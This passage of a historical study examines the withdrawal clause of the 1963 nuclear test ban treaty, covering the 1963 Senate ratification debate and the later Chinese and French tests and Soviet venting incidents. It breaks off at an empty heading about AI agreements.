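Kennedy sent the treaty to the Senate on 8 August, three days after the foreign ministers signed it. His *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) gave senators ten considerations to keep in mind. The fourth was that the treaty "protects our rights in the future", because nobody could amend it without American consent and any party could withdraw on three months' notice. Harriman had told Gromyko that the Senate would insist on a withdrawal clause, and Kennedy now presented it to senators as one of the treaty's advantages.

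Some critics in the Senate thought the withdrawal clause would let Moscow leave the treaty whenever it liked. Others thought the clause would keep the United States from testing for three months while Soviet scientists tested.

The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings with the Armed Services Committee and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on eleven days between 12 and 27 August. The published transcript, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), leaves out classified testimony. The administration started well because the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported ratification, though they set out their concerns in a secret eight-page statement of 12 August, which appears in the State Department's document list *August 1963*. After the first week, *Quick Approval Seen For Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a report in Rochester's Democrat and Chronicle, described the treaty as heading for "overwhelming ratification".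 The Foreign Relations Committee issued its favourable report on 3 September, and the full Senate began its debate six days later.

### Whether to wait after a Soviet violation

On the first day of debate, Senator Herman Talmadge of Georgia raised the notice period with J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Talmadge understood that a party had to give 90 days' notice before leaving, but that the United States would need to give none if the Soviet Union tested in violation of the treaty. Fulbright agreed, saying that in that case "all bets are off, so to speak". Talmadge suggested that the treaty would be void at that moment. Fulbright agreed again, but added that the United States should be sure the violation was clear and should not act on a trivial one.

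Wayne Morse of Oregon, a former law school dean, went further and compared a violation to putting a match to the treaty, after which nothing is left of it (Congressional Record, 1963). He complained that some newspaper editors did not know this doctrine.

The editors' argument had some merit. Under the International Law Commission's draft of that July, a serious violation did not end a treaty automatically, and an injured state acting alone could suspend it only towards the violator. Morse's version would also have helped the violator, because a Soviet test that ended the treaty would have freed the Soviet Union from it and made a second Soviet test lawful. The United States was better off with a rule that let it choose between suspending the treaty and holding Moscow to it.

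Kennedy was more careful in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), dated 10 September. He wrote that a Soviet test in breach of the treaty would entitle the United States to resume testing in the atmosphere "forthwith", but he did not claim that the treaty would end. His position was close to that of Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, and both positions went further than the Commission's draft.

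Schwelb notes that Arthur Dean, who had explained the 1962 draft in Geneva, compared it with the signed treaty in the hearings. The change in wording helped the administration argue that the United States could respond to a violation by testing without notice. The 1962 draft listed a violation as a ground for withdrawal and then prescribed a conference and a notice period, so a lawyer could have argued that a party responding to a violation had to follow that procedure. Article IV does not mention violations, which made it easier to argue that the clause left the injured parties' other rights alone. Gromyko had wanted violations out of the text to avoid casting suspicion on anyone, and he probably did not intend to strengthen the administration's argument.

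The right to respond at once was useful only if the United States could tell that a violation had happened. Fulbright said that the secret testimony on detection had amazed the committee. *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), from the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaty, reports testimony by Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research. He said that a country could not test above one kiloton in the atmosphere or at high altitude and be reasonably sure of escaping detection. In July the Joint Chiefs had put the figure at up to 20 kilotons for occasional high-altitude tests. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because the Chiefs were also counting tests that the United States might detect but could not prove.

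According to the Congressional Record for 11 September, Strom Thurmond of South Carolina raised a harder case, warning that the Soviet Union could test under water in its own lakes. Small explosions would escape detection, and larger ones would produce seismic signals indistinguishable from those of underground tests, which the treaty allowed. The United States then could not have shown that Moscow had broken the treaty, and would have had trouble justifying an immediate test in reply. It could still have withdrawn under Article IV, which does not require proof of a violation.

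### China, and explosions that nobody could trace

A test that China carried out on its own would not have violated the treaty, because China was not a party. Kennedy's right to test "forthwith" therefore would not have applied, and the United States would have had to give three months' notice first.

Kennedy left room for withdrawal over a Chinese test. His message of 8 August mentioned resuming atmospheric tests "if the actions of others so require", without limiting "others" to parties to the treaty. This fitted what he and his advisers had privately agreed in July. A Chinese explosion was plainly related to the subject matter of a test ban. It was much less obvious that one small device would jeopardize America's supreme interests, but the United States would have made that judgment itself.

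Senators were more worried that the Soviet Union would use China as cover for its own tests. Vance Hartke of Indiana had received about 4,500 messages on the treaty, roughly two to one in favour, and on 11 September he put the most common objections to Fulbright. One was that the Soviet Union could give China weapons and supervise the tests there. Fulbright replied that this would be a clear violation and that American experts had no doubt they would know about it. He said the treaty would then end, and the United States could withdraw because the withdrawal clause was "very lenient".

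The two halves of this answer are inconsistent, because a country does not need to withdraw from a treaty that has already ended. The second half was more useful, because withdrawal under Article IV did not depend on proving that Soviet technicians had been present.

Senator Russell Long of Louisiana did not believe that the United States would know who was behind a test. He imagined Soviet scientists taking a new weapon to China and testing it there, after which Moscow would deplore the explosion and send Beijing a note of protest. "For lack of proof, this Nation's hands would be tied," he said. He also described a blast some 500 miles south of Tasmania for which Albania might claim responsibility. Albania suited his example because the FAS Newsletter listed it as one of only four countries refusing to sign, along with France, China and North Korea.

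Long had a point about the law of breach, which requires identifying the state responsible. But he was wrong that a lack of proof would have prevented the United States from withdrawing under Article IV. The 1962 draft had a separate ground for explosions that nobody could trace, and the Soviet wording is broad enough to cover them without a separate ground. An American president could have decided that an unexplained explosion near Tasmania was an extraordinary event and given notice the same day. His difficulties would have been the three-month wait and persuading America's allies that an unexplained explosion justified withdrawal.

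### Who decides that the conditions exist

Rusk told the senators that the United States would "answer to no tribunal" when it decided whether to withdraw. The Soviet Union would have the same freedom. On 9 September Fulbright said the clause was so lenient that Moscow would have no need to end the treaty illegally, "when the withdrawal can be done legally very easily". He counted this as a protection for the United States.

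He also said that the military had insisted on the clause. This account was incomplete. The Western draft had contained a withdrawal clause since August 1962, and Harriman had cited the Senate when he defended it in Moscow. But the claim was useful with senators who trusted the Joint Chiefs more than the State Department.

Later in the same debate, Fulbright attacked the Connally reservation, another provision that let the United States judge its own case. The Senate had added it when the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the World Court, and it let the US government decide whether a dispute fell within that jurisdiction. Fulbright, who had voted against the reservation, called it "a good example of how a reservation can completely destroy a treaty".

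He did not explain why leaving the decision to each government would ruin one agreement and protect the other. The most likely explanation is that a government gives up more by using Article IV. It can use the Connally reservation to avoid a single lawsuit and keep everything else it gained by joining the court. Under Article IV, it gives up the whole treaty, including its rivals' promises not to test, and must give them three months' notice. This makes casual withdrawal less attractive even though nobody can review the decision.

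### The President and the Senate

Article IV gives the right of withdrawal to "each Party" and does not specify who exercises it for the United States. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but contains no rule for ending one.

In March 1963 Rusk told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee there was no doubt whatever that a test ban would come to the Senate as a treaty. Kennedy wrote in his message of 8 August that amendments would need American consent, "including the consent of the Senate". Later in the same sentence he described the right to withdraw, but he mentioned no role for the Senate in withdrawal.

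Kennedy may have meant to keep the decision for himself, though this is an inference from an omission. In his letter of 10 September, he promised "all necessary steps" to protect national security if another party broke or abandoned the treaty, but he did not commit to asking the Senate first. On 9 September, Fulbright, Talmadge and Morse had discussed resuming tests without suggesting that the Senate should vote on it.

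If withdrawal had required a two-thirds vote of the Senate, a president would have been much less free to leave the treaty than a Soviet leader, and the vote would have added to the notice period. On the other hand, the two-thirds rule exists so that no president can commit the country alone, and releasing it from a commitment can matter as much as making one. Barry Goldwater of Arizona, who led some of the opposition to the test ban, later argued this second view in court. In December 1978 he and other members of Congress sued President Carter over his decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, which also allowed withdrawal on notice. The Supreme Court dismissed the case a year later without deciding whether the president could end the treaty alone.

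Congress did have one strong check on any decision to resume testing, because it controlled the money for test sites, ships and laboratories. A president who withdrew from the treaty without these could not have carried out tests.

### Too easy for Moscow

Talmadge told the Senate that the Soviet Union had broken some 50 of its 52 treaties. If that was true, a treaty that was easy to leave looked almost worthless.

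Fulbright disputed the figure. He pointed to a list of 27 agreements in the hearing record that the Soviet Union appeared to have kept, though he admitted that a number were minor. Some of the broken agreements were minor too. In one case, Moscow had postponed a $285 million grant to Yugoslavia for five years. He thought there had been relatively few breaches since Stalin's death in 1953, and named access to Berlin as the most important exception.

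His main answer was that the Soviet Union kept treaties that suited it, and that this one did. He thought the tests of 1961 and 1962 had given Soviet scientists confidence that they were roughly level with the Americans in many critical areas. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened Soviet leaders. Moscow had already accepted a worse quarrel with China for the sake of the treaty, it needed to spend more on agriculture and consumer goods, and it did not want nuclear weapons to spread. Rusk had made a similar argument in March.

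If Fulbright was right, a stricter withdrawal clause would have added little, because a government that no longer wanted the treaty would have found a way out. The actual clause at least gave such a government a reason to announce its departure when it might otherwise have cheated.

But Fulbright also observed that recent Soviet violations had "sought the color of legal justification", and he hoped that needing legal arguments might eventually lead the Soviet Union to obey the law. Article IV weakens that hope a little, because it gives a respectable legal argument to any government willing to call something an extraordinary event. The other parties would still get three months' warning, which is more than they had in 1961.

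Jack Miller of Iowa worried that the Soviet Union had an even easier way out, because it had signed the treaty but not ratified it. He thought it might delay ratification for months or years while the United States felt bound. Fulbright answered that the treaty would not take effect until all three original parties had deposited their ratifications, so the United States would stay free to test until then. His staff telephoned the State Department during the debate and learned that a joint committee and both chambers of the Supreme Soviet had endorsed the treaty, but that its Presidium had not yet acted.

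### Too slow for Washington

Other senators thought 90 days was too long for the United States to wait. Russell Long asked the physicist Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of the treaty, what would happen if the Soviet Union developed a missile defence and then broke the treaty just long enough to prove that it worked. Teller was virtually certain that the United States would not have time to do the same. He thought the Americans would be lucky to start meaningful tests within three months, while the Soviet Union could leave in a day and set off 100 or 500 explosions in the following week. Teller said of the Soviets that "they will have won the world" if the results were good, and would have lost only a treaty if they were bad.

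Thurmond made a similar argument in the Senate, calling the treaty a matter of "heads, they win, and tails, we lose". He believed that Moscow had reached technical parity by ending the testing moratorium without warning in 1961, and saw no reason why it could not gain a clear lead by doing the same again.

In both scenarios, the Soviet Union ignores the notice period. The United States would then have claimed the right to test immediately, so Article IV would not have delayed it. Teller's real complaint was that American scientists could not be ready in time, which a shorter notice period would not have changed.

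Supporters of the treaty doubted that a few weeks or months would make a decisive difference. George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, pointed out that a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop, including its non-nuclear parts. Brown testified that the main problems of missile defence were detecting warheads early, telling them from decoys and handling many objects at once. Most of these had little to do with nuclear testing. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared the race between offence and defence to one between a hare and a tortoise, in which the tortoise has no chance unless the hare goes to sleep. McNamara said that enough American weapons would survive a Soviet first strike to destroy the enemy.

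These replies were strong against Teller's example. In his scenario, the Soviet Union had to build and install an entire missile defence before testing the crucial part, and American intelligence would have had years to notice. Washington could have argued under Article IV that a huge new system designed around untested nuclear warheads was already an extraordinary event, whereas the 1962 draft would not have let it start to withdraw before an explosion.

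Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, raised a problem that the clause handled less well. He feared that American scientists might invent a radically new weapon that they could prove only by testing it above ground. A single test had proved the atomic bomb, and another the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Under the treaty, he said, the United States could only lock the idea in a safe and pray that Soviet scientists did not have it too.

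The United States would have had difficulty withdrawing over a discovery in its own laboratory. Article IV covers events that jeopardize a country's supreme interests, and such a discovery would be an opportunity. Washington could have claimed that a rival was bound to make the same discovery, but it would have been withdrawing over a Soviet weapon that might not exist. Kennedy drew the opposite conclusion from the history of the first bomb. He reminded the Senate that the Hiroshima bomb had needed only one test, and argued that everyone would be safer if nobody could carry out such tests.

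### Whether a president would dare

In July the Joint Chiefs had doubted that the government would use its right to leave the treaty, partly because friendly countries would press it to overlook a violation.

Long's remarks showed how strong that pressure might be. He said he would oppose the treaty even though he acknowledged that rejecting it would embarrass Kennedy at home and abroad. More than 80 countries had signed by then, and leaving after joining them would have been more embarrassing than refusing to join. Long also thought that Americans would hold their own government to its word more strictly than Soviet citizens could. If the United States secretly tested a bomb at sea, he said, a crew member would come home and talk, and some people would probably want to impeach the president.

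The administration could not prove that a future president would act, but Kennedy's letter made hesitation politically harder. Once he had publicly claimed the right to resume testing "forthwith", a president who detected a Soviet test and did nothing would have had to explain why. The letter did less to discourage hesitation over an ambiguous signal or a Chinese test. It contained no commitment to act in either case, and these were the cases in which allies were most likely to urge patience.

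### The four safeguards

The Joint Chiefs judged that the treaty's military disadvantages were "not so serious as to render it unacceptable", but they made their support depend on four safeguards:

- a comprehensive programme of underground tests
- strong nuclear weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly if another party violated or abandoned the treaty
- better means of detecting violations

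Almost nobody at the hearings questioned the need for the safeguards, which answered much of the complaint about the withdrawal clause. Better detection would help the government know when it had a reason to leave the treaty. Laboratories and underground tests would keep weapons designers at work, and staying ready to resume the banned tests would let the country do so once it had left.

Readiness mattered most because a country can prepare to test during the notice period. If the United States gave notice and started preparing on the same day, it would have to wait for the notice period or the preparations, whichever took longer. The table applies this to several preparation times. It assumes that the United States would not have to give notice after a Soviet violation but would have to give three months' notice after a Chinese test.

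| Time needed to prepare an atmospheric test | Basis for the figure | Wait after a Soviet violation | Wait after a Chinese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Hypothetical | 1 month | 3 months |
| 3 months | Teller's best case, August 1963 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Nearly 8 months | American response to the Soviet tests of September 1961 | Nearly 8 months | Nearly 8 months |
| About 12 months | American readiness in mid-1963 | About 12 months | About 12 months |

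The eight months in 1961 and 1962 include time Kennedy spent deciding, so they probably overstate the technical delay. Even so, the notice period would have delayed a test only if the United States could prepare one in less than three months, and by Teller's own estimate it could barely do that. The senators argued over whether to wait after a violation, but in 1963 waiting would have added almost no delay. It would have added a significant delay only if the readiness safeguard had worked very well.

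McNamara promised "a readiness to test in every relevant environment" and called this a firm national policy. He expected it to deter Moscow from ending the treaty, because Moscow would gain less from a surprise if the United States could soon reply. But according to Fulbright's summary in the Congressional Record, York and Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, both said that nobody could keep the laboratories ready to resume atmospheric testing instantly. They thought the country could resume within a period that carried no unacceptable risk.

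Thurmond replied with Kennedy's own words. On 2 March 1962 the president had said that top scientists would not go on preparing for an experiment that might never take place, and that large laboratories could not stand by waiting for another country to break an agreement. "We have explored this alternative thoroughly, and found it impossible of execution," he had concluded. Thurmond added that test crews need a target date as much as a missile crew needs a countdown, and that only Moscow would know when a surprise breach would come. If the Americans kept setting dates and cancelling them, he argued, their crews would lose heart and their preparations would suffer.

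This was probably the best argument any opponent made about the clause. Kistiakowsky partly answered it by saying that the laboratories had kept up their research during the moratorium, when they could not test at all, and would find it easier to do so under a treaty that allowed underground tests. Fulbright added that the laboratories had increased their staffs in those years and that the first American underground test had followed the Soviet resumption by about two weeks. But Nitze had said the year before that the laboratories had lost some of their energy.

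Underground testing dealt with Kennedy's worry that scientists would get bored. It did less to keep ready the aircraft, ships and island bases that an atmospheric series required, because underground tests did not use them. Maintaining them would cost money every year for tests the government hoped never to carry out.

The safeguards also had a drawback for people who wanted the treaty to slow the arms race. Several witnesses said the treaty might speed it up, and the administration planned to expand underground testing beyond its existing programme for fiscal year 1964. According to the FAS Newsletter, the New York Times thought it necessary to remind readers that a test ban was not supposed to spur the arms race. Most of the technical witnesses, however, thought the race need not accelerate.

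### Kennedy's written assurances

On Monday 9 September, the day the debate opened, Kennedy met Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, the Democratic and Republican leaders in the Senate. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*, they agreed that he would send the Senate a letter about American plans under the treaty. The letter is dated 10 September, and Dirksen read it to the Senate on 11 September.

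Kennedy gave eight assurances, which he called "unqualified and unequivocal". Four of them matched the safeguards:

- The United States would carry out underground tests "vigorously and diligently".
- It would maintain a posture of readiness to resume testing in the three environments.
- It would expand and improve its detection facilities as required.
- It would maintain strong weapons laboratories.

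The other four dealt with nuclear weapons in war, Soviet forces in Cuba, the status of East Germany and the peaceful use of nuclear explosions.

He did not say how many weeks or months the country should need to prepare a test. A posture of readiness could mean being able to test in a month or in a year, and the table above shows how much depended on the difference. He was also relying on Congress for money, and he opened the list by expressing confidence that Congress would support his policies.

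His wording covered any Soviet tests "in violation of the treaty", which would have included an underground test whose debris crossed a border. Fulbright had told the Senate two days earlier that the United States should not act on a trivial violation, so he probably claimed more freedom in the letter than the government expected to use.

Some opponents gave the assurances little weight. Milward Simpson of Wyoming asked whether anyone should believe Kennedy's promise to act if Cuba was used to get around the treaty. Thurmond said he saw no reason to. He pointed out that Soviet personnel were still on the island and that the administration had never obtained the promised inspections there.

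### Reservations and understandings

Kennedy's letter had a great advantage over a formal condition because no other country had to accept it. If the Senate had attached a reservation that changed American obligations, the government would have had to send it to every other party.

Fulbright had a memorandum printed in the record that called a vote for any reservation "tantamount to a vote against the treaty". By its count, a reservation would need the approval of 85 countries. An understanding, which only states how the Senate reads the text, could have the same effect if another government thought it changed the bargain. The memorandum was advocacy. Under questioning from Miller, Fulbright conceded that the Senate had a perfect right to adopt reservations and that an interpretation on a purely domestic matter would have no legal effect on the treaty, but he thought it unwise to take the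 risk.

His committee had therefore put its interpretations in its report and kept them out of the resolution of approval. One of them addressed the question that had most alarmed the State Department's lawyers, whether the treaty's ban on "any other nuclear explosion" covered the use of nuclear weapons in war. In a telephone call to Rusk on 24 July, which the Office of the Historian records, Chayes predicted that the phrase would almost certainly lead the Senate to attach a reservation about such use. The committee instead wrote in its report that the treaty did not limit the president's choice of weapons in a crisis, and Kennedy repeated the point in his letter. Kennedy likewise addressed the right to test after a violation in a public statement, without changing the treaty's text.

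Some senators still wanted formal conditions. Thomas Dodd of Connecticut submitted a set of understandings on 11 September, and the United States ratified the treaty without them. The Senate took up several reservations on 23 September. Under the agreed rules, which Wheeler (1963), in *Executive Calendar*, sets out, each proposal could have an hour of debate, divided equally between the two sides. Three of them lost heavily:

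- Goldwater wanted to make the treaty depend on the withdrawal of Soviet forces from Cuba. The University Daily Kansan's *Goldwater Ties A-Treaty to Cuba Policy* (1963) gives the result as 75 to 17 against. Jacob Javits of New York had warned that it would drive Khrushchev back into Mao's arms.
- John Tower of Texas wanted to delay the treaty until the original parties had added adequate on-site inspection. The Senate rejected this by 76 to 16, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129* (1963), an entry in a database of roll-call votes.
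- Tower also wanted the Soviet Union to pay its arrears for United Nations peace and security operations first. This lost by 82 to 11, as Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 128* (1963) records.

None of the three would have changed Article IV, although critics had complained about it for weeks. They may have seen that any change would apply to both sides. A shorter notice period would have helped the United States respond, but it would also have let Moscow leave sooner. Narrower grounds for withdrawal would have restricted Moscow, but they would also have made it harder for the United States to leave in response to a Chinese bomb.

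### The votes

The Foreign Relations Committee had recommended the treaty by 16 votes to 1. But a report by Stennis's Preparedness Subcommittee, part of the Armed Services Committee, found "serious—perhaps even formidable" military and technical disadvantages in ratification. The FAS Newsletter remarked that the report quoted only three American generals and the Soviet defence minister. Dirksen announced his support for the treaty on the day the report appeared, which lessened its impact.

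On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 votes more than the two-thirds majority it needed. Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that only the size of the majority had ever been in serious doubt. Richard Russell and Stennis opposed the treaty, mainly on military grounds. Jackson and Symington, whose views on defence carried weight with other senators, voted for it without much enthusiasm. Many senators who voted for the treaty still doubted that any agreement with Moscow could be safe. According to the FAS Newsletter, press reports were already describing their reluctance as a damper on Kennedy's plans for further arms control.

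## What happened when China and France tested

China exploded its first nuclear device in the atmosphere on 16 October 1964, a year and six days after the treaty took effect. A Chinese test was the event Harriman had most wanted the withdrawal clause to cover. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980 (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). In January 1965, a Soviet underground test sent debris beyond the Soviet border. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union withdrew from the treaty over any of these tests.

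### October 1964

Kennedy's advisers had agreed in July 1963 to reconsider the American position if China seemed about to test. By September 1964 a test was clearly coming, and Rusk predicted it in public on the 29th. Johnson's senior advisers had met two weeks earlier, but McGeorge Bundy's record of the meeting covers military action, not withdrawal from the treaty. They preferred letting China test to launching an unprovoked attack on its nuclear facilities. They also considered approaching Moscow. One idea was that both governments might extend the ban by giving up underground testing, and hold China to account if it tested.

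In an address to the country two days after the explosion, Johnson promised that states without nuclear weapons would have America's "strong support against some threat of nuclear blackmail" (quoted in Shaker, 1980, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). He also said that the United States would continue to support the test ban, and he invited China to join it.

The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, called on Rusk on 20 October, less than a week after Khrushchev's fall. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1964), he said China would need some time to become a nuclear power, and he suggested extending the treaty to all environments as a next step. Rusk replied that this would need adequate verification. The memorandum is an uncleared draft that the department never distributed, but the suggestion it attributes to Dobrynin was standard Soviet policy.

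U.S. officials discussed the same question over the following months. In November, Foster proposed a new effort for a comprehensive test ban, arguing that it might lead India, Israel and Sweden to decide against building weapons. ACDA's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (1968), an internal history of Foster's agency, follows the debate into 1966 and mentions no official who wanted to leave the existing treaty. In August 1965 the Joint Chiefs warned that China would have a considerable nuclear capability by the early 1970s, but they were arguing against further limits on testing, not for resuming tests in the atmosphere.

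Moscow was reluctant even to criticize China. In June 1965, a month after the second Chinese test, the UN Disarmament Commission condemned continued testing and asked all states to join the treaty. The United States voted for the resolution, but the Soviet Union abstained because the text implicitly condemned China, which was not there to answer.

### Debris over Japan

The Soviet test of 15 January 1965 raised a different problem, because a party to the treaty had probably broken it. Seaborg, still chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described the American response in his journal.

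The Committee of Principals met on 19 January. McCone reported that the United States had picked up substantial debris over Japan, and he felt strongly that the test had violated the treaty. Seaborg wanted a public statement that it had not. Most of the others did not want to treat the test as a violation but thought it unwise to say so publicly. They generally agreed that the leak was an accident.

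McCone had the stronger legal argument, because the treaty's debris rule makes no exception for accidents or small amounts. The others were probably right about the politics, since an accusation would have forced the government to decide what to do next.

Johnson approved a press release that afternoon. Ball wanted to issue it quickly because the Japanese would probably detect the debris and announce it themselves. In the release, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) reported "a certain amount of venting" and said that nobody would receive a measurable dose and that the State Department had asked Moscow for information, but it did not mention a violation.

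Three days later, before the Soviet government had answered, Dobrynin asked for an explanation of an American reactor test, since the treaty covers more than weapons tests. On 12 January engineers in Nevada had deliberately run a rocket reactor called KIWI until it destroyed itself. Dobrynin told Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior Soviet specialist, that the two events might be similar "in that both may have been accidents".

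The Americans replied that the reactor had released about 15,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, over a period thousands of times longer than a nuclear explosion takes. That is about as much energy as three and a half tons of TNT releases. Dobrynin made clear that he was not convinced, according to the State Department's notes to its published documents. The comparison was weak, because the KIWI test was neither an accident nor, on the American figures, an explosion of the kind the treaty's drafters had in mind. But it gave Moscow a complaint to set against the American one.

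The Soviet Union replied on 25 January about that month's test. It admitted that some debris had leaked into the atmosphere, but said the amount was so insignificant that fallout outside Soviet territory "should be excluded". It denied that the debris had crossed the border, rather than claiming that small amounts were allowed. The American and Japanese measurements contradicted this denial.

Foster had drafted a stern reply to Moscow, warning that another such incident would jeopardize the treaty's existence and asking what the Soviets would do to prevent one. Seaborg objected because an American underground test, Pike, had also leaked by accident. His scientists did not fully understand why, and he could not promise that it would never happen again. He told Rusk that he felt caught between a strict reading of the treaty and the safeguards, which committed the government to vigorous underground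 testing.

The safeguards that had helped win the Senate's consent now made the treaty harder to enforce, because a government that planned many underground tests of its own could not easily insist that no debris ever cross a border. The Principals set Foster's note aside. In a short statement, they summarized the Soviet answer and said the American evaluation was continuing.

Congress was less forgiving. When McCone briefed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 4 February, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper said he considered the test a deliberate violation (Warner 1965, *DCI Briefing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*). McCone also read out a proposed note to Moscow. On 30 March Thompson gave Dobrynin a note, probably a later version of the same text, and Dobrynin passed it on without comment. A month later Dobrynin delivered a complaint about an American engineering explosion, probably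 the cratering test Palanquin, and Thompson made no comment either.

### Why the governments sent notes

Article IV offered little help in this case. The United States could have called the leak an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject matter, but it could hardly have claimed in good faith that a harmless amount of debris had jeopardized its supreme interests. Withdrawing would also have ended the US promise not to test in the atmosphere, and the Soviet Union could then have justified leaving too. The law of breach was not much better suited, because an accidental leak was unlikely to count as a material breach.

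The treaty provided no milder response, so the governments relied on ordinary diplomacy, which they also used for questions about future explosions. When the United States agreed to help Australia study the use of nuclear explosives to dig a harbour, the Soviet government asked whether the project would be consistent with the treaty, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

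The leaks continued, and the two governments kept exchanging notes about them. On 16 January 1975, ten years after the Semipalatinsk test, an American official reminded the Soviet embassy of the importance of full compliance (*Telegram 12344 From the Department of State*). Moscow answered in March that the appropriate authorities were taking measures to fulfil the treaty. In June Washington replied that this was not "adequate reassurance" (*Telegram 133038 From the Department of State*), and in July Moscow said it had nothing to add (*Telegram 301860 From the Department of State*). In 1976 Moscow complained that American explosions on 3 January and 4 February had also sent radioactive products abroad (*Telegram 92577 From the Department of State*).

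These exchanges let Washington object to the debris without threatening to leave the treaty. They did not stop the leaks, and each government could answer a complaint with one of its own.

Some officials wanted a step between sending a diplomatic note and withdrawing. In July 1965 ACDA proposed a comprehensive ban as a protocol to the 1963 treaty. Under the proposal, a party could take a suspicious event to a consultative committee. If the accused state did not answer satisfactorily, the complaining state could demand an inspection, and could withdraw if the accused state refused. An accused state could also clear itself by inviting inspectors. In 1966 the Swedish delegate in Geneva, Alva Myrdal, suggested a similar system called "verification by challenge". She pointed out that without such a system, the only sanction for a violation was to abandon the treaty.

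Both proposals would have used the right to withdraw as a way to get evidence. An innocent state that valued the treaty would have had a reason to admit inspectors, while a state that refused them would have given the others a public justification for leaving. Neither proposal was adopted. The Principals decided in August 1965 to keep the existing American position, and the following summer the Soviet Union ruled out all on-site inspection.

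### France in the Pacific

Moscow had deliberately kept its reservation about France vague, and for the first years the only French tests it could object to were underground ones in Algeria. On 2 July 1966 France began testing in the atmosphere over its Pacific islands, and by 1974 it had carried out about forty such tests there.

Soviet leaders are not known to have treated the Pacific tests as grounds for withdrawal. They had argued that France was testing on behalf of the Western alliance, but that argument became awkward in spring 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle announced that French forces would leave NATO's military command. He ended a long state visit to the Soviet Union on 1 July, the day before the first Pacific explosion. The Soviet government was courting him and had little reason to use his tests as an excuse for leaving a popular treaty. This explanation is inferred from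 the timing, since the Soviet deliberations are not available.

Australia and New Zealand, both parties to the treaty, objected much more strongly. In 1973 they sued France in the International Court of Justice. The Court never decided whether atmospheric testing was lawful, because France announced that it would test only underground after its 1974 series. Withdrawing from the treaty would have been pointless for Australia and New Zealand because it would have given them the right to test weapons they did not have.

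### Why neither power left

The best explanation is that both superpowers could do most of the testing they wanted underground. In January 1966 the Joint Chiefs argued that the United States needed missile defences, better-protected missiles and missiles with several warheads. They wanted large underground tests for this work and opposed a treaty that would have limited such tests, but they did not ask for atmospheric tests. The National Security Archive says underground testing had become "a routine event" for the superpowers.

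China's weakness was another reason the United States and the Soviet Union stayed in the treaty, especially at first. Dobrynin's remark to Rusk suggests that Moscow saw no immediate danger, and ACDA argued in July 1965 that the United States still had the nuclear superiority it had when it signed the treaty. China's weakness explains less about later years. China exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and later built long-range missiles, yet neither country returned to atmospheric testing. If Chinese weakness had been the main reason for staying, the case for leaving should have grown stronger during the 1970s.

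It is harder to measure how far fear of embarrassment kept the United States and the Soviet Union in the treaty, because officials who never proposed leaving had no need to write down the consequences. Washington was asking other countries to join the treaty and to give up nuclear weapons, and withdrawing would have undermined both requests. The State Department also thought in 1965 that a wider ban would worsen relations between Moscow and Beijing, to America's benefit. But the United States and the Soviet Union may have stayed simply because leaving would not have stopped any Chinese or French tests.

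The wording Harriman and Gromyko had argued over made almost no difference to these decisions. The table shows how the main drafts would have applied to what happened.

| Event | Western draft, August 1962 | American text, 17 July 1963 | American amendments, 19 July 1963 | Article IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese atmospheric tests from 1964, French from 1966 | Yes, if the party thought they might jeopardize its security | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the party decided they jeopardized its supreme interests |
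| French underground tests in Algeria | No | Only if debris crossed a border | No | Arguable |
| Soviet leak of January 1965 | Yes, as a violation | Yes, as a violation | Probably not | Arguable, but hard to claim in good faith |

Every draft would have let the United States withdraw over the Chinese bomb and the Soviet Union withdraw over the French tests in the Pacific. Ball and the Senate critics had feared that the vague Soviet wording would lead to a casual withdrawal. It did not, but this is not strong evidence that such wording is safe, because neither power had much reason to leave under any text. The clause would have faced a harder test if one of them had badly needed a weapon that required atmospheric testing. The lack of withdrawals also does not show that the clause was unnecessary, because there might have been no treaty without it.

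### Later treaties and the treaty today

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, repeats the grounds of Article IV almost word for word and keeps the three-month notice period. It adds that a departing state must also notify the UN Security Council and state the extraordinary events it relies on. These requirements restored part of what the West had given up in Moscow. The 1972 missile defence treaty, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty use the same formula with six months' notice. Governments have invoked these later clauses. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 and the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2019.

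No party is known to have withdrawn from the 1963 treaty. Kimball and Boese counted 124 parties in 2003. China and France never joined, although both stopped testing in the atmosphere.

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Vladimir Putin then told Russian officials to draft proposals on possible test preparations. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a secret explosive test in June 2020.

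These statements mainly concerned the 1996 treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. The United States signed it but has not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Under the 1963 treaty, either country could resume underground testing without giving notice, as long as no debris crossed its borders.

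## Withdrawal terms for early AI agreements

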